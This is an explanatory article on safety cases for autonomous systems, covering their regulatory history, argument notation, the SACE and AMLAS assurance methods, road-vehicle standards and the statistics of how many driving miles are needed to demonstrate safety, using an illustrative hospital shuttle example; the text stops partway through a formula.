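# Safety cases for autonomous systems: how verification evidence is used to argue readiness and maturity

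## What is a safety case, and what does it mean for an autonomous system to be ready?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The practice developed in British nuclear power and offshore oil. Engineers now also write safety cases for railways, military aircraft and ships, and increasingly for machines that act without a human operator, such as driverless cars and inspection robots. Employees of the company that builds or runs the system usually write the safety case, and its readers include regulators, independent assessors and the managers who must decide whether the system may enter service. "Assurance case" is a wider term that also covers properties such as security.

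In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) defines the purpose of a safety case as giving readers a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" that a system is "acceptably safe" to use in a stated context. Kelly says "acceptably" because no system can be made absolutely safe, so a safety case has to show that the remaining risk is tolerable by some stated measure. The context matters because almost anything is dangerous if people misuse it. Kelly's example is a house-brick, which is hard to argue is safe without saying how it will be used.

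Kelly also distinguishes the argument from the document. Many of the safety cases Kelly reviewed contained hundreds of pages of failure analysis but very little about how that analysis bore on safety, so readers had to guess at the reasoning. A long report titled "Safety Case" is therefore not a safety case unless it explains how its evidence supports the claim that the system is safe.

### From nuclear licences to Piper Alpha

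Safety cases began at nuclear sites. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires every British nuclear plant to hold a licence, and a standard licence condition obliges the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case (Wilkinson, 2002, *Safety Cases*). According to Nuclear Engineering International, a preliminary safety report, written before construction, was introduced because the state electricity utility feared that inspectors would demand changes to a half-built plant.

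Chemical plants followed after two accidents. An explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people in 1974, and a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy led to a European directive. From 1984, British manufacturers with major hazards on site had to write safety reports. These rules did not yet cover offshore oil on 6 July 1988, when an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that regulations should require the operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. Parliament responded with regulations in 1992, and after 30 November 1995 no one could lawfully run an installation in British waters unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, had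 accepted its safety case.

The offshore rules required more than the earlier chemical ones. *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992), written by the head of HSE's offshore division, explains that a chemical plant's report only had to give certain information, while an offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate. Because a demonstration can fail, the regulator needed the power to refuse it.

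Early signs were encouraging but hard to interpret. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reported evidence of a substantial reduction in risk, at a cost to the industry of £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. But HSE was judging its own regulations, and the companies had other reasons to change. University researchers surveyed 21 of the companies about their safety management systems, the processes an organisation uses to find, control and monitor risk. Nine said the regulations had directly influenced their systems. Ten of the other twelve said the Cullen report had been the main influence.

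### Why not just follow a standard?

Under the older approach, called prescription, a regulator specifies what to build or do, and inspectors check that people have done it. Wilkinson cites British rules of 1965 that barred anyone from using a power press after its tools were set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act 1961, by contrast, required every dangerous part of machinery to be "securely fenced" but left the factory to work out which parts and how. Prescription has had successes. Many people credited the press rules, backed by active inspectors, with a dramatic fall in accidents.

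A fixed rule works badly where installations differ. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, describes a company whose fire-drenching nozzles kept blocking because sea water corroded them. Inspectors noted the blockages and the company cleared them, but others had formed by the next inspection. Much of the area could not have sustained a fire, yet the rule required the company to drench it anyway. If the company had been allowed to drench only the places that could burn, it could have fitted much larger nozzles that would not block and directed the available water to those places.

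A prescriptive standard also rests on an argument, usually unstated, that a machine built to its requirements will be safe. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, point out that an auditor can check every document a standard demands without examining that argument. This causes trouble when a new kind of machine breaks one of the standard's assumptions. For instance, a standard may assume that safety functions are simple and respond in much the same way in any situation, as an emergency stop does, but a robot that steers around a person has to adapt its response to its surroundings.

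The two approaches overlap in practice. A safety case has to address the standards that apply to the system. Wilkinson notes that once a regulator accepts an offshore safety case, it becomes an offence to operate in a way that departs from it, so the operator has in effect prescribed rules for itself. Driverless vehicles are heading for a similar mixture, with ISO standards for particular kinds of hazard, the American standard UL 4600 for the safety case as a whole, and a 2026 United Nations regulation on automated driving.

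### Claims, arguments and evidence

One invented example is a driverless shuttle that carries patients and staff along a fixed route on a hospital campus at up to 20 km/h. All numbers given for it are illustrative.

A very small piece of its safety case might fill three boxes:

| Box | Content (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Claim | The shuttle stops before it reaches an adult standing in its lane. |
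| Argument | The shuttle needs most room to stop at top speed, fully loaded, on a wet road. If its sensors detect the person from farther away than that, it can stop in time. |
| Evidence | Test reports from 200 wet-road runs: longest stopping distance 8 m, shortest detection distance 20 m. |

At 20 km/h the shuttle covers 5.6 m each second. If it takes half a second to react, it travels 2.8 m before it starts braking. Braking at 3 m/s² then takes another 5.2 m (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration), for a total stopping distance of 8 m.

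A margin of 12 m is generous for this claim, which concerns an adult already standing in the lane. But a child who steps out from behind a parked ambulance 5 m ahead is already within the stopping distance when the sensors can first detect them, and another thousand runs with a standing adult would not change that. The case needs a further claim about hidden pedestrians, probably supported by a lower speed near parked vehicles. Setting out the argument exposes this gap, which the favourable test report alone would not show.

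The same pattern applies to much larger systems. *Safety cases*, a June 2026 guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation for its inspectors, includes a sample claim that reactor fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products, in normal operation and in anticipated faults. The evidence might include calculations, experiments and operating experience. Under the guide, inspectors should not insist on any particular notation.

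Many engineers choose one anyway, because long arguments in prose are hard to follow. Researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language for arguments, in the early 1990s. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines six core symbols:

| Symbol | Shape | What it holds | Shuttle example (illustrative) |
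|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The shuttle does not strike people on its route |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that links a goal to smaller goals | Argue over each kind of encounter with a person |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Wet-road braking report |
| Context | Rounded box | The scope in which a claim or strategy applies | Fixed route, up to 20 km/h, daylight |
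| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement deliberately left unsupported | The hospital keeps delivery vans off the route |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | A reason for choosing a claim or strategy | The list of encounters comes from a study of the site |

Arrows with solid heads run from a goal down to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads attach context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond under a goal marks it as unfinished. The diagram must not contain loops, because a claim could then support itself. An author who draws two smaller goals beneath a larger one is asserting that the two together are enough to establish it, and that assertion may be wrong. SCSC states explicitly that using GSN does not make an argument true. The notation helps readers see clearly where to object.

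### Terms for driverless vehicles

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while engaged. Driver-assistance products are not ADSs because they require a person to watch the road.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the developers intend the system to operate, such as roads, speeds, weather and traffic. It supplies much of what Kelly calls context. The shuttle's ODD might be its campus route, up to 20 km/h, in daylight, without snow or thick fog. Setting these limits also means that the shuttle has to recognise when it is leaving its ODD and stop somewhere safe, for example if thick fog arrives halfway round the route.

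Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that the requirements and the finished system achieve safety in actual use. Suppose the shuttle is required to detect a standing adult at 20 m. The test runs verify that it does. Validation includes checking whether "a standing adult" was the right requirement for a hospital, where people use wheelchairs, lie on trolleys and sometimes fall over. A system can pass every verification test and still be dangerous if its requirements omit something that matters for safety.

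Some risk always remains after all protective measures have been taken, and this is called residual risk. The top claim in a road vehicle's safety case is usually the "absence of unreasonable risk", which means that the residual risk is no higher than society's norms accept. The developer of a driverless car therefore has to justify the risk that remains. British safety law differs slightly in requiring operators to reduce risk as far as is "reasonably practicable". Neither phrase specifies a numerical limit. Barrell explains that British operators can weigh a risk against the time, trouble, cost and difficulty of avoiding it, but they carry the burden of proof, so they have to justify each precaution they decline to take.

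### What makes autonomy harder to assure

The safety of an ordinary car depends partly on its driver, who will usually notice if a sensor fails or a tree has fallen across the road. Without a driver, the developers have to build that ability into the machine and produce evidence that it works. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. A group discussing a track-inspection robot observed that human-operated systems often cope better with trespassers. Participants also wanted evidence that human operators could intervene when needed. That is reasonable, but it means the safety case must also include claims about what a remote operator can see and how quickly that operator can act.

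Machinery engineers traditionally deal with hazards in a fixed order: design them out, add protective devices for those that remain, and warn users about the rest. The shuttle's low top speed is an example of the first step. Adler and Klaes argue that this approach works less well for autonomous systems, because designing out every hazard often leaves a machine too limited to be useful, and simple protective devices respond the same way whatever the situation. A shuttle that makes an emergency stop across the ambulance entrance replaces one hazard with another. Developers therefore want responses that fit the circumstances, but these depend on perceiving the scene and predicting what will happen next, which can introduce hidden assumptions. An infrared camera used to detect workers, for example, works only if their body heat shows through whatever they are wearing.

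In an open environment, nobody can list all such assumptions in advance. Adler and Klaes give the example of mobile robots in a work yard with cyclists and many other moving objects. If the engineers did not anticipate a type of object, a robot's evasive manoeuvre may be wrong for it, even though the software meets its specification.

Machine learning makes this worse, because a learned component has no complete specification. Nobody can define in terms of pixels everything that counts as a pedestrian, so developers supply labelled examples and training produces a rule from them. SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), which is guidance for all industries, treats AI and machine learning as the greatest assurance challenges in the field.

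The established standards offer little help here. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety functions, sorts them into levels and prescribes development methods for each, but the methods suit hand-written code. At the most demanding level, the target is a failure in no more than one in 10,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of common classifiers at between one in ten and one in a thousand. Those figures date from 2022, and a vehicle that misreads one camera frame may still stop, because its camera captures the same person in many frames. But a person who looks unusual in one frame will probably look unusual in the next, so developers cannot multiply the error rates of individual frames to calculate the chance of missing the person in all of them.

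A safety case has to be kept up to date as the software changes. ONR expects nuclear operators to review their safety cases comprehensively at least every ten years, with controlled updates in between, but the developer of a driverless vehicle may release new software many times a year. Retraining a network to recognise wheelchairs better can also alter how it responds to bicycles, so test results from the old version do not automatically hold for the new one.

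### Readiness and maturity

Readiness is whether a specific configuration of a system may now be used for a specific purpose. Maturity is how complete, stable and well tested the system, its evidence and its safety processes are. People often confuse the two, which is risky when a company wants to expand.

Suppose a company has run driverless taxis for five years in a dry city with wide, straight streets. Its software rarely behaves unexpectedly, its records are complete, and its staff investigate every incident within days. The system is mature by any sensible standard. The company now proposes to launch the same software in a city with trams, steep hills and snow. The system is not ready for that city despite its five years of service, because those years included no trams or snow.

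Under SCSC's rules for Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), context attached to a goal applies to the whole argument beneath it, so changing the operational design domain (ODD) at the top means rechecking every claim below. A quick check will be enough to confirm many of them, such as those about how the vehicle responds when a computer fails or how the company trains its remote staff. Claims about stopping distance and the detection of other road users will need new tests, and perhaps new engineering.

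A system can also be ready without being mature. A first prototype of the hospital shuttle is immature in every respect, yet it may be ready to drive slowly around an empty, fenced car park with an engineer's hand on the stop button, because its safety case only has to support a modest claim. ONR applies a similar principle to nuclear plants. Early in design, a safety case consists largely of claims and intentions, but it must be adequate for each stage before the project enters that stage. The shuttle's developers would have to make their case again before the first patient boarded.

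## How does an argument lead from a test result to the claim that a system is safe?

Engineers use what happened in particular tests to argue that a system will be safe in service. They connect the two through a chain of intermediate claims, and each step rests on assumptions that could be wrong. The table shows one such chain for the hazard that the hospital shuttle strikes a pedestrian. All shuttle numbers in this section are illustrative.

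| Level | Claim or result (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The shuttle is acceptably safe on its campus route, at up to 20 km/h, in daylight, without snow or thick fog. |
| Hazard | The risk that the shuttle strikes a pedestrian is acceptably low. |
| Safety requirement | The shuttle stops before it reaches any person who is in its lane 20 m ahead. |
| Detector requirement | The detector reports each such person in at least 5 of the 14 camera frames taken as the shuttle closes from 20 m to 12 m. |
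| Test result | The detector did this in all 2,000 recorded approaches. |

A reader can check the chain by asking, for each row, how it could be true while the row above it is false.

### From the whole shuttle to one hazard

The top claim covers every way the shuttle could hurt someone, so the developers divide the claim by hazard. Besides striking a pedestrian, the shuttle might hit another vehicle, throw a standing passenger to the floor, trap someone in a door or catch fire. The developers argue that if they have dealt with each of these hazards, the shuttle as a whole is acceptably safe.

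The argument that a system is safe fails if its list of hazards is incomplete. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer in which new hazards emerged only after doctors began using it. In one, the system correctly found cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. A list containing only missed cancers and false alarms would not include this hazard.

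The step can also fail when the list is complete. Ten risks that are each just tolerable may add up to an intolerable one. Hazards also interact. Harder braking, for example, protects pedestrians but is more likely to throw passengers over. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), a white paper from a consortium of vehicle manufacturers, suppliers and engineers, adds that one organisation may rely on a false assumption about another's work. The shuttle's developers might assume that the gardeners keep the hedge beside a crossing short, when nobody has told the gardeners that it matters. According to MISRA, no single organisation is responsible for checking that such assumptions fit together on public roads. A hospital can check them more easily because it controls the whole site.

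### From the hazard to the detector

The safety requirement describes how the whole shuttle should behave around people in its lane. Meeting it would not be enough to control the pedestrian hazard, because it does not cover every dangerous encounter. For example, a child who steps out from behind a parked ambulance was not in the lane when the shuttle was 20 m away, so the hazard claim needs a separate requirement for hidden pedestrians.

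The detector requirement comes from a calculation. At 20 km/h the shuttle takes about 1.4 seconds to close from 20 m to 12 m, and a camera taking ten frames a second records 14 frames in that time. Suppose the driving software brakes once the detector has reported a person in five frames. If it brakes by the 12 m mark, the shuttle stops within 8 m, with 4 m to spare. The calculation assumes that the camera keeps up its frame rate, the software acts on what the detector reports, and the road gives enough grip. Each assumption needs its own evidence elsewhere in the safety case.

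The wording of the requirement matters too. Suppose the engineers had required the detector to report people in 95% of frames, averaged over a test of 1,000 people with 14 frames each. A detector that missed 50 people in all 14 of their frames and never missed anyone else would fail in 700 of the 14,000 frames, which is exactly 5%. It would meet the requirement, but the shuttle would not brake for those 50 people. Counting frames separately for each person avoids this.

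### Where the test data break the chain

The last step goes from 2,000 successful approaches to the claim that the detector meets its requirement throughout the operational design domain (ODD). This assumes that the recordings resemble the conditions in the ODD.

Suppose the team recorded all of them on dry days between May and August. The ODD excludes snow and thick fog but allows rain, and daylight at any time of year. If the hospital is in northern England, the noon sun is about 60 degrees above the horizon in June but only about 13 degrees in late December. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, describe a passenger shuttle whose cameras work poorly in strong sunlight at a sharp angle to the road, so that it might drive too close to the footpath. The same glare could also hide a person in the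 lane.

The 2,000 results are still correct, but they support a claim only about dry summer days, and another 10,000 summer recordings would not broaden it. Suppose the team records 300 approaches in low winter sun and the detector fails in nine of them. The developers could exclude low sun from the ODD, which narrows the top claim and takes the shuttle out of service for much of the winter. They could add a radar, which sunlight does not dazzle, and write new requirements for the two sensors together. Or they could train the detector on winter images and test it again on winter images not used in training. None of these options supports a claim about rain, which needs its own recordings.

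### SACE: an argument for the whole system

SACE, the guidance that contains the glare example, is a general method for building safety cases of this kind. Researchers at the University of York first issued it in 2022 and revised its verification stage in July 2026. At the end of each of SACE's eight stages, engineers use the evidence they have produced to fill in part of the argument.

| SACE stage | What engineers do | Main evidence |
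|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Define what the system does by itself, where, and in what scenarios | Reports checking that the definitions are complete |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Analyse the decisions the system may have to make | Decision analysis and a check of the resulting list |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Write safety requirements for the whole system | Justification that they control every hazardous scenario |
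| 4. Safety requirements | Pass requirements down to subsystems and components | Justification that the original intent survives |
| 5. Design | Choose the architecture, backups and monitors | Design log, justification and independent review |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Look for dangers that the design itself introduces | Safety analysis report |
| 7. Out-of-context operation | Plan for leaving the intended conditions | Reports on recognising the boundary, crossing it and limiting risk outside it |
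| 8. Verification | Test the system, or prove properties of a model of it | Verification plan, log and results |

Stage 1 affects what the later tests will find. Hawkins and colleagues advise that a shuttle in a pedestrian area should treat children and adults as separate elements of its operating domain, because a single "people" category could hide differences that matter for safety. If the domain lists only people, a test plan can appear to cover them even if it includes no children.

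In Stage 2, engineers compare what is actually there, what the system detects, and what it might do. For the shuttle, the obvious danger is that it fails to detect a person in the lane and drives on. The analysis also identifies the opposite error, in which the shuttle stops sharply for a person who is not there and a cyclist behind may run into it. A team that considered only missed pedestrians might create this second hazard by making the detector too sensitive.

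Stages 4 to 6 repeat as engineers divide the system into smaller parts. At every level, the argument needs evidence that the design meets its requirements and that it has not introduced new dangers. For example, engineers could not have analysed a particular camera's weaknesses, such as sensitivity to glare, before choosing it, so a requirement written earlier may not account for them.

The plans for when something fails or the shuttle leaves its intended conditions also need numbers. If its long-range sensors fail, the shuttle might use its short-range sensors to continue at a much lower speed to a safe place. It might instead hand control to a person, but Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an automated car. At 20 km/h, the shuttle would travel nearly 200 m in that time. A remote operator would face a different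 task, but this delay suggests that the shuttle should be able to stop without waiting for one.

SACE requires a definition of "sufficiently safe" but does not supply one. Hawkins and colleagues note that the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, asked the public to choose between three definitions based on comparison with human drivers, and none won majority support. SACE also covers only work done before deployment, and only one machine at a time. A company with a fleet of shuttles would need further arguments about maintenance and about how the shuttles affect one another.

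### AMLAS: an argument for the learned component

A pedestrian detector is usually a neural network, and SACE refers engineers to a companion method for such components, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). AMLAS explains how to turn a requirement about the world into one that a network can meet. In its example, a car is 50 m from a crossing, and its detector has to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. The network draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each pedestrian it finds. The requirement for the network is that no bounding box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian.

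Engineers can measure whether a detector meets this requirement, but it covers only part of the original one. A detector that drew no boxes at all would meet it, so a second requirement must limit how many pedestrians the detector may miss.

AMLAS has six stages. Paterson and colleagues illustrate them with a detector for stop signs.

| AMLAS stage | Main evidence | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
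| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, with descriptions of the system and environment | Detect any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of frames within 80 m |
| 2. Requirements | Requirements in machine-learning terms, and a check of them | A precision score of at least 0.90, across set ranges of rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | Data sets, a log of how the team made them, and checks | Only signs found on British roads |
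| 4. Learning | The model, a development log and internal test results | Choose the model with the best balance of missed and false signs |
| 5. Verification | Results on data kept apart from development | Extra images that combine fog, low light and partly hidden signs |
| 6. Deployment | Checks of the hardware and tests of the installed component | Repeat the tests after compressing the model for the car's computer |

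The score in Stage 2 is mean average precision, which combines how many real signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well its boxes fit. Like the 95% average for the shuttle, a good score can hide a few signs that the detector misses in every frame. Paterson and colleagues therefore require developers to show that a model which reaches the score also meets the original safety requirements.

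The example also limits false reports to fewer than 1% of frames. With a camera running at 30 frames a second, a rate of 1% would mean a false stop sign about every three seconds. This limit is tolerable only if the rest of the car ignores a sign that appears in a single frame, so the detector's requirement depends on how another component behaves.

In Stage 3, the developers check whether their data match the intended use. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that do not apply in Britain. There are also too few images of heavy rain, so the team adds artificial ones. This fills the gap, but the argument now depends on the assumption that artificial rain affects the detector in the same way as real rain. The artificial images are weak evidence until the team has compared them with real wet-weather recordings.

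The data sets also have to stay separate. Developers train and adjust the model on one set and choose between candidate models with another. They should never see the verification set, because a model tuned to particular images can do well on them and badly on new ones.

Engineers have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system, an emergency braking system for cars and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. These studies show that people can follow the method on realistic problems, but they do not compare the safety of systems built with and without it. Paterson and colleagues say that how to set precise metrics for the safety requirements is still an open question.

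### How the two arguments join

The top claim of an AMLAS argument is that the component satisfies the safety requirements given to it, in a defined environment. The argument includes an explicit assumption that those requirements are the right ones. The system's safety case must support that assumption, using evidence produced in Stage 4 of SACE. In the shuttle's chain, SACE covers the reasoning from the top claim about the shuttle down to the safety requirements on its detector, and AMLAS covers the rest, down to the test results.

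Each argument can be sound on its own even if the two cover different environments. Suppose the hospital asks for a later evening service, and the system engineers extend the ODD to include dusk. If the machine-learning team keeps working from the old description, it will correctly show that the detector works in daylight, but the system argument also depends on it working at dusk. Somebody therefore has to compare the stated environments whenever either one changes.

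### What the road-vehicle standards contribute

Developers of road vehicles also draw on published standards, and four of them bear on different parts of the pedestrian argument.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a chip failure that stops the shuttle's brakes from responding. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could injure people, how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. The ratings determine how rigorous the development work must be. In an ordinary car, engineers can sometimes count on the driver to avoid a collision, but the shuttle has no driver. Applying the standard provides the safety case with claims about faults, supported by failure analyses and tests.

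ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken. For example, the shuttle may hit someone because winter sun dazzles its camera, even though the camera is working as designed. Engineers using the standard look for conditions that trigger such behaviour, including previously unknown ones, and for foreseeable misuse. This work supports the safety case's claim that normal performance is good enough throughout the ODD.

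ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating an automated driving system (ADS) as a whole. MISRA explains that work at this level is necessary because developers can build an unsafe vehicle from safe parts. For example, the shuttle's detector and brakes might each meet their requirements while the software between them responds too late. The guidance helps developers connect evidence about the parts to claims about how the vehicle drives.

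UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case has to address, so an assessor can ask why a developer has omitted one. It also calls for safety performance indicators (SPIs), measurements taken after launch that can show a claim in the safety case to be false. It does not prescribe particular tests or set a pass mark for safety.

None of the four specifies how slowly the shuttle should pass a parked ambulance, so the shuttle's developers have to work out a speed and justify it.

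### Evidence about the product and about the process

Product evidence describes the machine, including its stopping distances, its detector results and the ways its circuits can fail. Process evidence describes how people built, tested and manage the machine, and includes review records, staff training and audits of the safety management system. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle engineering company, proposed that safety case reports for automated vehicles contain both, along with an argument for why the evidence as a whole is sufficient.

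Good process evidence cannot make up for missing product evidence, because a careful team can follow every procedure and still build a shuttle whose detector fails in low sun. But the value of test results also depends on the process behind them. If the developers had trained the detector on the same 2,000 recordings they later used to test it, the count of successes would be accurate but would be very weak evidence of how the detector handles new people. The SACE argument for testing therefore requires evidence that the tests were sufficient and that the team carried them out in a trustworthy way, as well as evidence that the system passed. The verification log supports the claim that the testing was trustworthy by recording what people did, when, and what went wrong.

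In the stop-sign case, the developers trained the staff who labelled signs by drawing boxes around them, and checked a random sample of the boxes. The training is process evidence, and it makes mistakes less likely. The sample is product evidence, and it gives an estimate of how many mistakes remain. Where both are available, the sample should count for more. Process evidence matters most where measurement is difficult, as with a programming error so rare that no test is likely to trigger it. An independent review of the design might find that error, but finding none would not prove that there are none.

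### Reusable patterns, and vehicles that take instructions

SACE and AMLAS supply argument patterns, which are templates with gaps for the details of a particular system. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), authors mark the gaps with curly brackets. A template might contain the claim "the risk of {hazardous scenario} is acceptably low", with an instruction to repeat it for every scenario on the list. Patterns save work and make authors less likely to forget a claim.

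Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument from another safety case can be dangerous if it does not suit the new system. An argument pattern reduces this danger because it keeps the general reasoning but leaves out the details of the old system, so the author has to supply new ones. A pattern can still make a poor argument look complete if the author fills the gaps carelessly. For example, a pattern for a car with a driver might include the claim that the driver takes over when the system fails. An author could replace "driver" with "remote operator" and produce a tidy diagram without showing that the operator can react in time.

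New kinds of machine may need new safety case patterns. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called RAISE for vehicles that take instructions in ordinary language. These vehicles use vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and text into driving actions. A passenger might tell such a vehicle to reverse or overtake when doing so would cause a crash.

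RAISE has one pattern for arguing that the vehicle rejects dangerous instructions and another for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Both are necessary, because a vehicle that refused every instruction would satisfy the rejection pattern. If someone collapsed on the hospital shuttle and a passenger asked it to stop, ignoring the request could cause harm. Conventional hazard analysis covers only what might go wrong, so Yu and colleagues extended it to record what should happen when the vehicle obeys a safe instruction. They then divided the argument into nine driving situations, including changing lanes, overtaking and reversing.

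Yu and colleagues tried the method on SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator and relies on a camera. The trial shows how to construct such an argument, but it is limited evidence that the patterns will work elsewhere, because they were developed partly by analysing SimLingo. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and malicious instructions for later work. The situations they use are also broad. The same instruction could be safe at an empty junction and dangerous at a crowded one, but "at an intersection" covers both. Their procedure includes searching the system's documents for evidence to support each of the lowest claims, but it has no explicit step for seeking defeaters, the reasons to doubt a claim.

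## How much operation without serious harm is enough?

A developer could try to support the top claim more directly by running the vehicle for a long time and counting how often it hurts someone. This is hard because serious harm is rare even with human drivers. Americans drive between 70 and 90 million miles for each road death, so a driverless car that has covered a million miles without killing anyone could still be many times more dangerous than a human driver.

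### The zero-event formula

Suppose a vehicle causes an average of R deaths per mile, and every mile carries the same risk. The chance of no death in one mile is 1 − R, so the chance of no death in n miles is (1 − R)ⁿ. When R is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−Rn).

Now let R be the highest rate that the developer would accept. A vehicle at this rate might complete the test without a death by luck, and the developer wants the chance of that to be small, say 5%. For a confidence level C (here 95%), the test must therefore be long enough that e^(−Rn) = 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives:

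n = −ln(1 − C) / R

To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle's death rate is below a given limit, the vehicle has to drive about three times the average distance between deaths at that limit, without a death. The multiplier is −ln(0.05), which is about 3.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), applied this formula to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3.0 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

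A death during the test means the test has to be longer, but it does not prove that the car is worse than human drivers. The chance of at most one death in n miles is e^(−Rn)(1 + Rn), which falls to 5% when Rn reaches 4.74. At the 2013 rate, a test that allows one death requires 435 million miles, and a test that allows two requires 578 million.

Before the test begins, the developer has to decide how many deaths to allow. Suppose a developer plans a test of 275 million miles without a death, but one occurs, and the developer then extends the test to 435 million miles. A car exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the original test and a further 2.6% chance of passing after the extension, so the total chance of a false pass is 7.6%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) warns against extending tests for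 this reason.

The human rate also changes over time. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), it was 1.34 in 2022 and has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014.

| Human deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 (2013) | 275 million | 435 million |
| 1.2 (within the range since 2014) | 250 million | 395 million |
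| 1.34 (2022) | 224 million | 354 million |

The test gets shorter when human drivers get worse, because the car has less to beat.

A test that allows no deaths also rejects many good vehicles. A car with half the 2013 human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Even a car with a tenth of the human rate would fail about a quarter of the time.

### Why less serious crashes give an answer sooner

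The required distance is inversely proportional to the event rate, so an event that is 70 times as common requires one seventieth of the driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distances for three outcomes at 95% confidence. The numbers in the column headings are human drivers' rates per 100 million miles.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
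|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, given no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than this (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row is so demanding because an estimate within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take a very long time with a safe car.

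Large differences in safety take far fewer miles to detect than small ones. If a car's true death rate is a fifth of the rate for human drivers, it has an 87% chance of passing a test that allows up to two deaths in 578 million miles. Detecting a 20% improvement takes about twenty times that distance.

Developers therefore start by comparing minor collisions. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the driverless taxi company Waymo judged that 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the two least severe classes of collision. But a low rate of minor collisions does not guarantee a low rate of deaths. For example, a car that avoids nearly all minor collisions might still fail to recognise an overturned lorry once in 50 million miles.

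A small operator can accumulate only a little driving evidence. In the hospital shuttle example (all numbers illustrative), four shuttles that each cover 100 km a day, 300 days a year, drive 120,000 km annually. To show that the shuttles cause less than one serious injury per 10 million km, the operator would need 30 million km without one, which would take 250 years. About eight days without a needless emergency stop would be enough to show that such stops happen less than once per 1,000 km. That result helps estimate the injury rate only if the developers also know how often a needless stop hurts someone.

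All these distances assume that events occur independently, the system stays the same, and the test reproduces the mix of conditions in the operational design domain (ODD).

### Using what the engineers already know

"95% confidence" means that a car exactly at the limit would pass the test only 5% of the time. It does not mean a 95% probability that the car being tested meets the limit. To calculate the probability that it does, the developers need a starting belief, called a prior, which they update with the test results using Bayes's rule.

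The choice of prior can greatly change the required distance. Betschinske and colleagues compare two priors meant to express ignorance. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, requires the same distance as the zero-event formula, which is 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's example. Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on rates near zero and lowers the requirement to 176 million miles, without any new evidence about the car. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to turn expert knowledge into a better one.

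Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have applied a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference, to road testing. Engineers state only the part of the prior they think they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The method then uses the least favourable prior that fits this statement.

When there are no deaths, that prior is easy to find. It puts the 90% at exactly a tenth of the human rate, the worst value the statement allows. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, where a car is unacceptable but has the best chance of getting through the test by luck. Call the engineers' initial confidence θ and their claimed rate ε. After n miles without a death, the probability that the car meets the limit R is at least:

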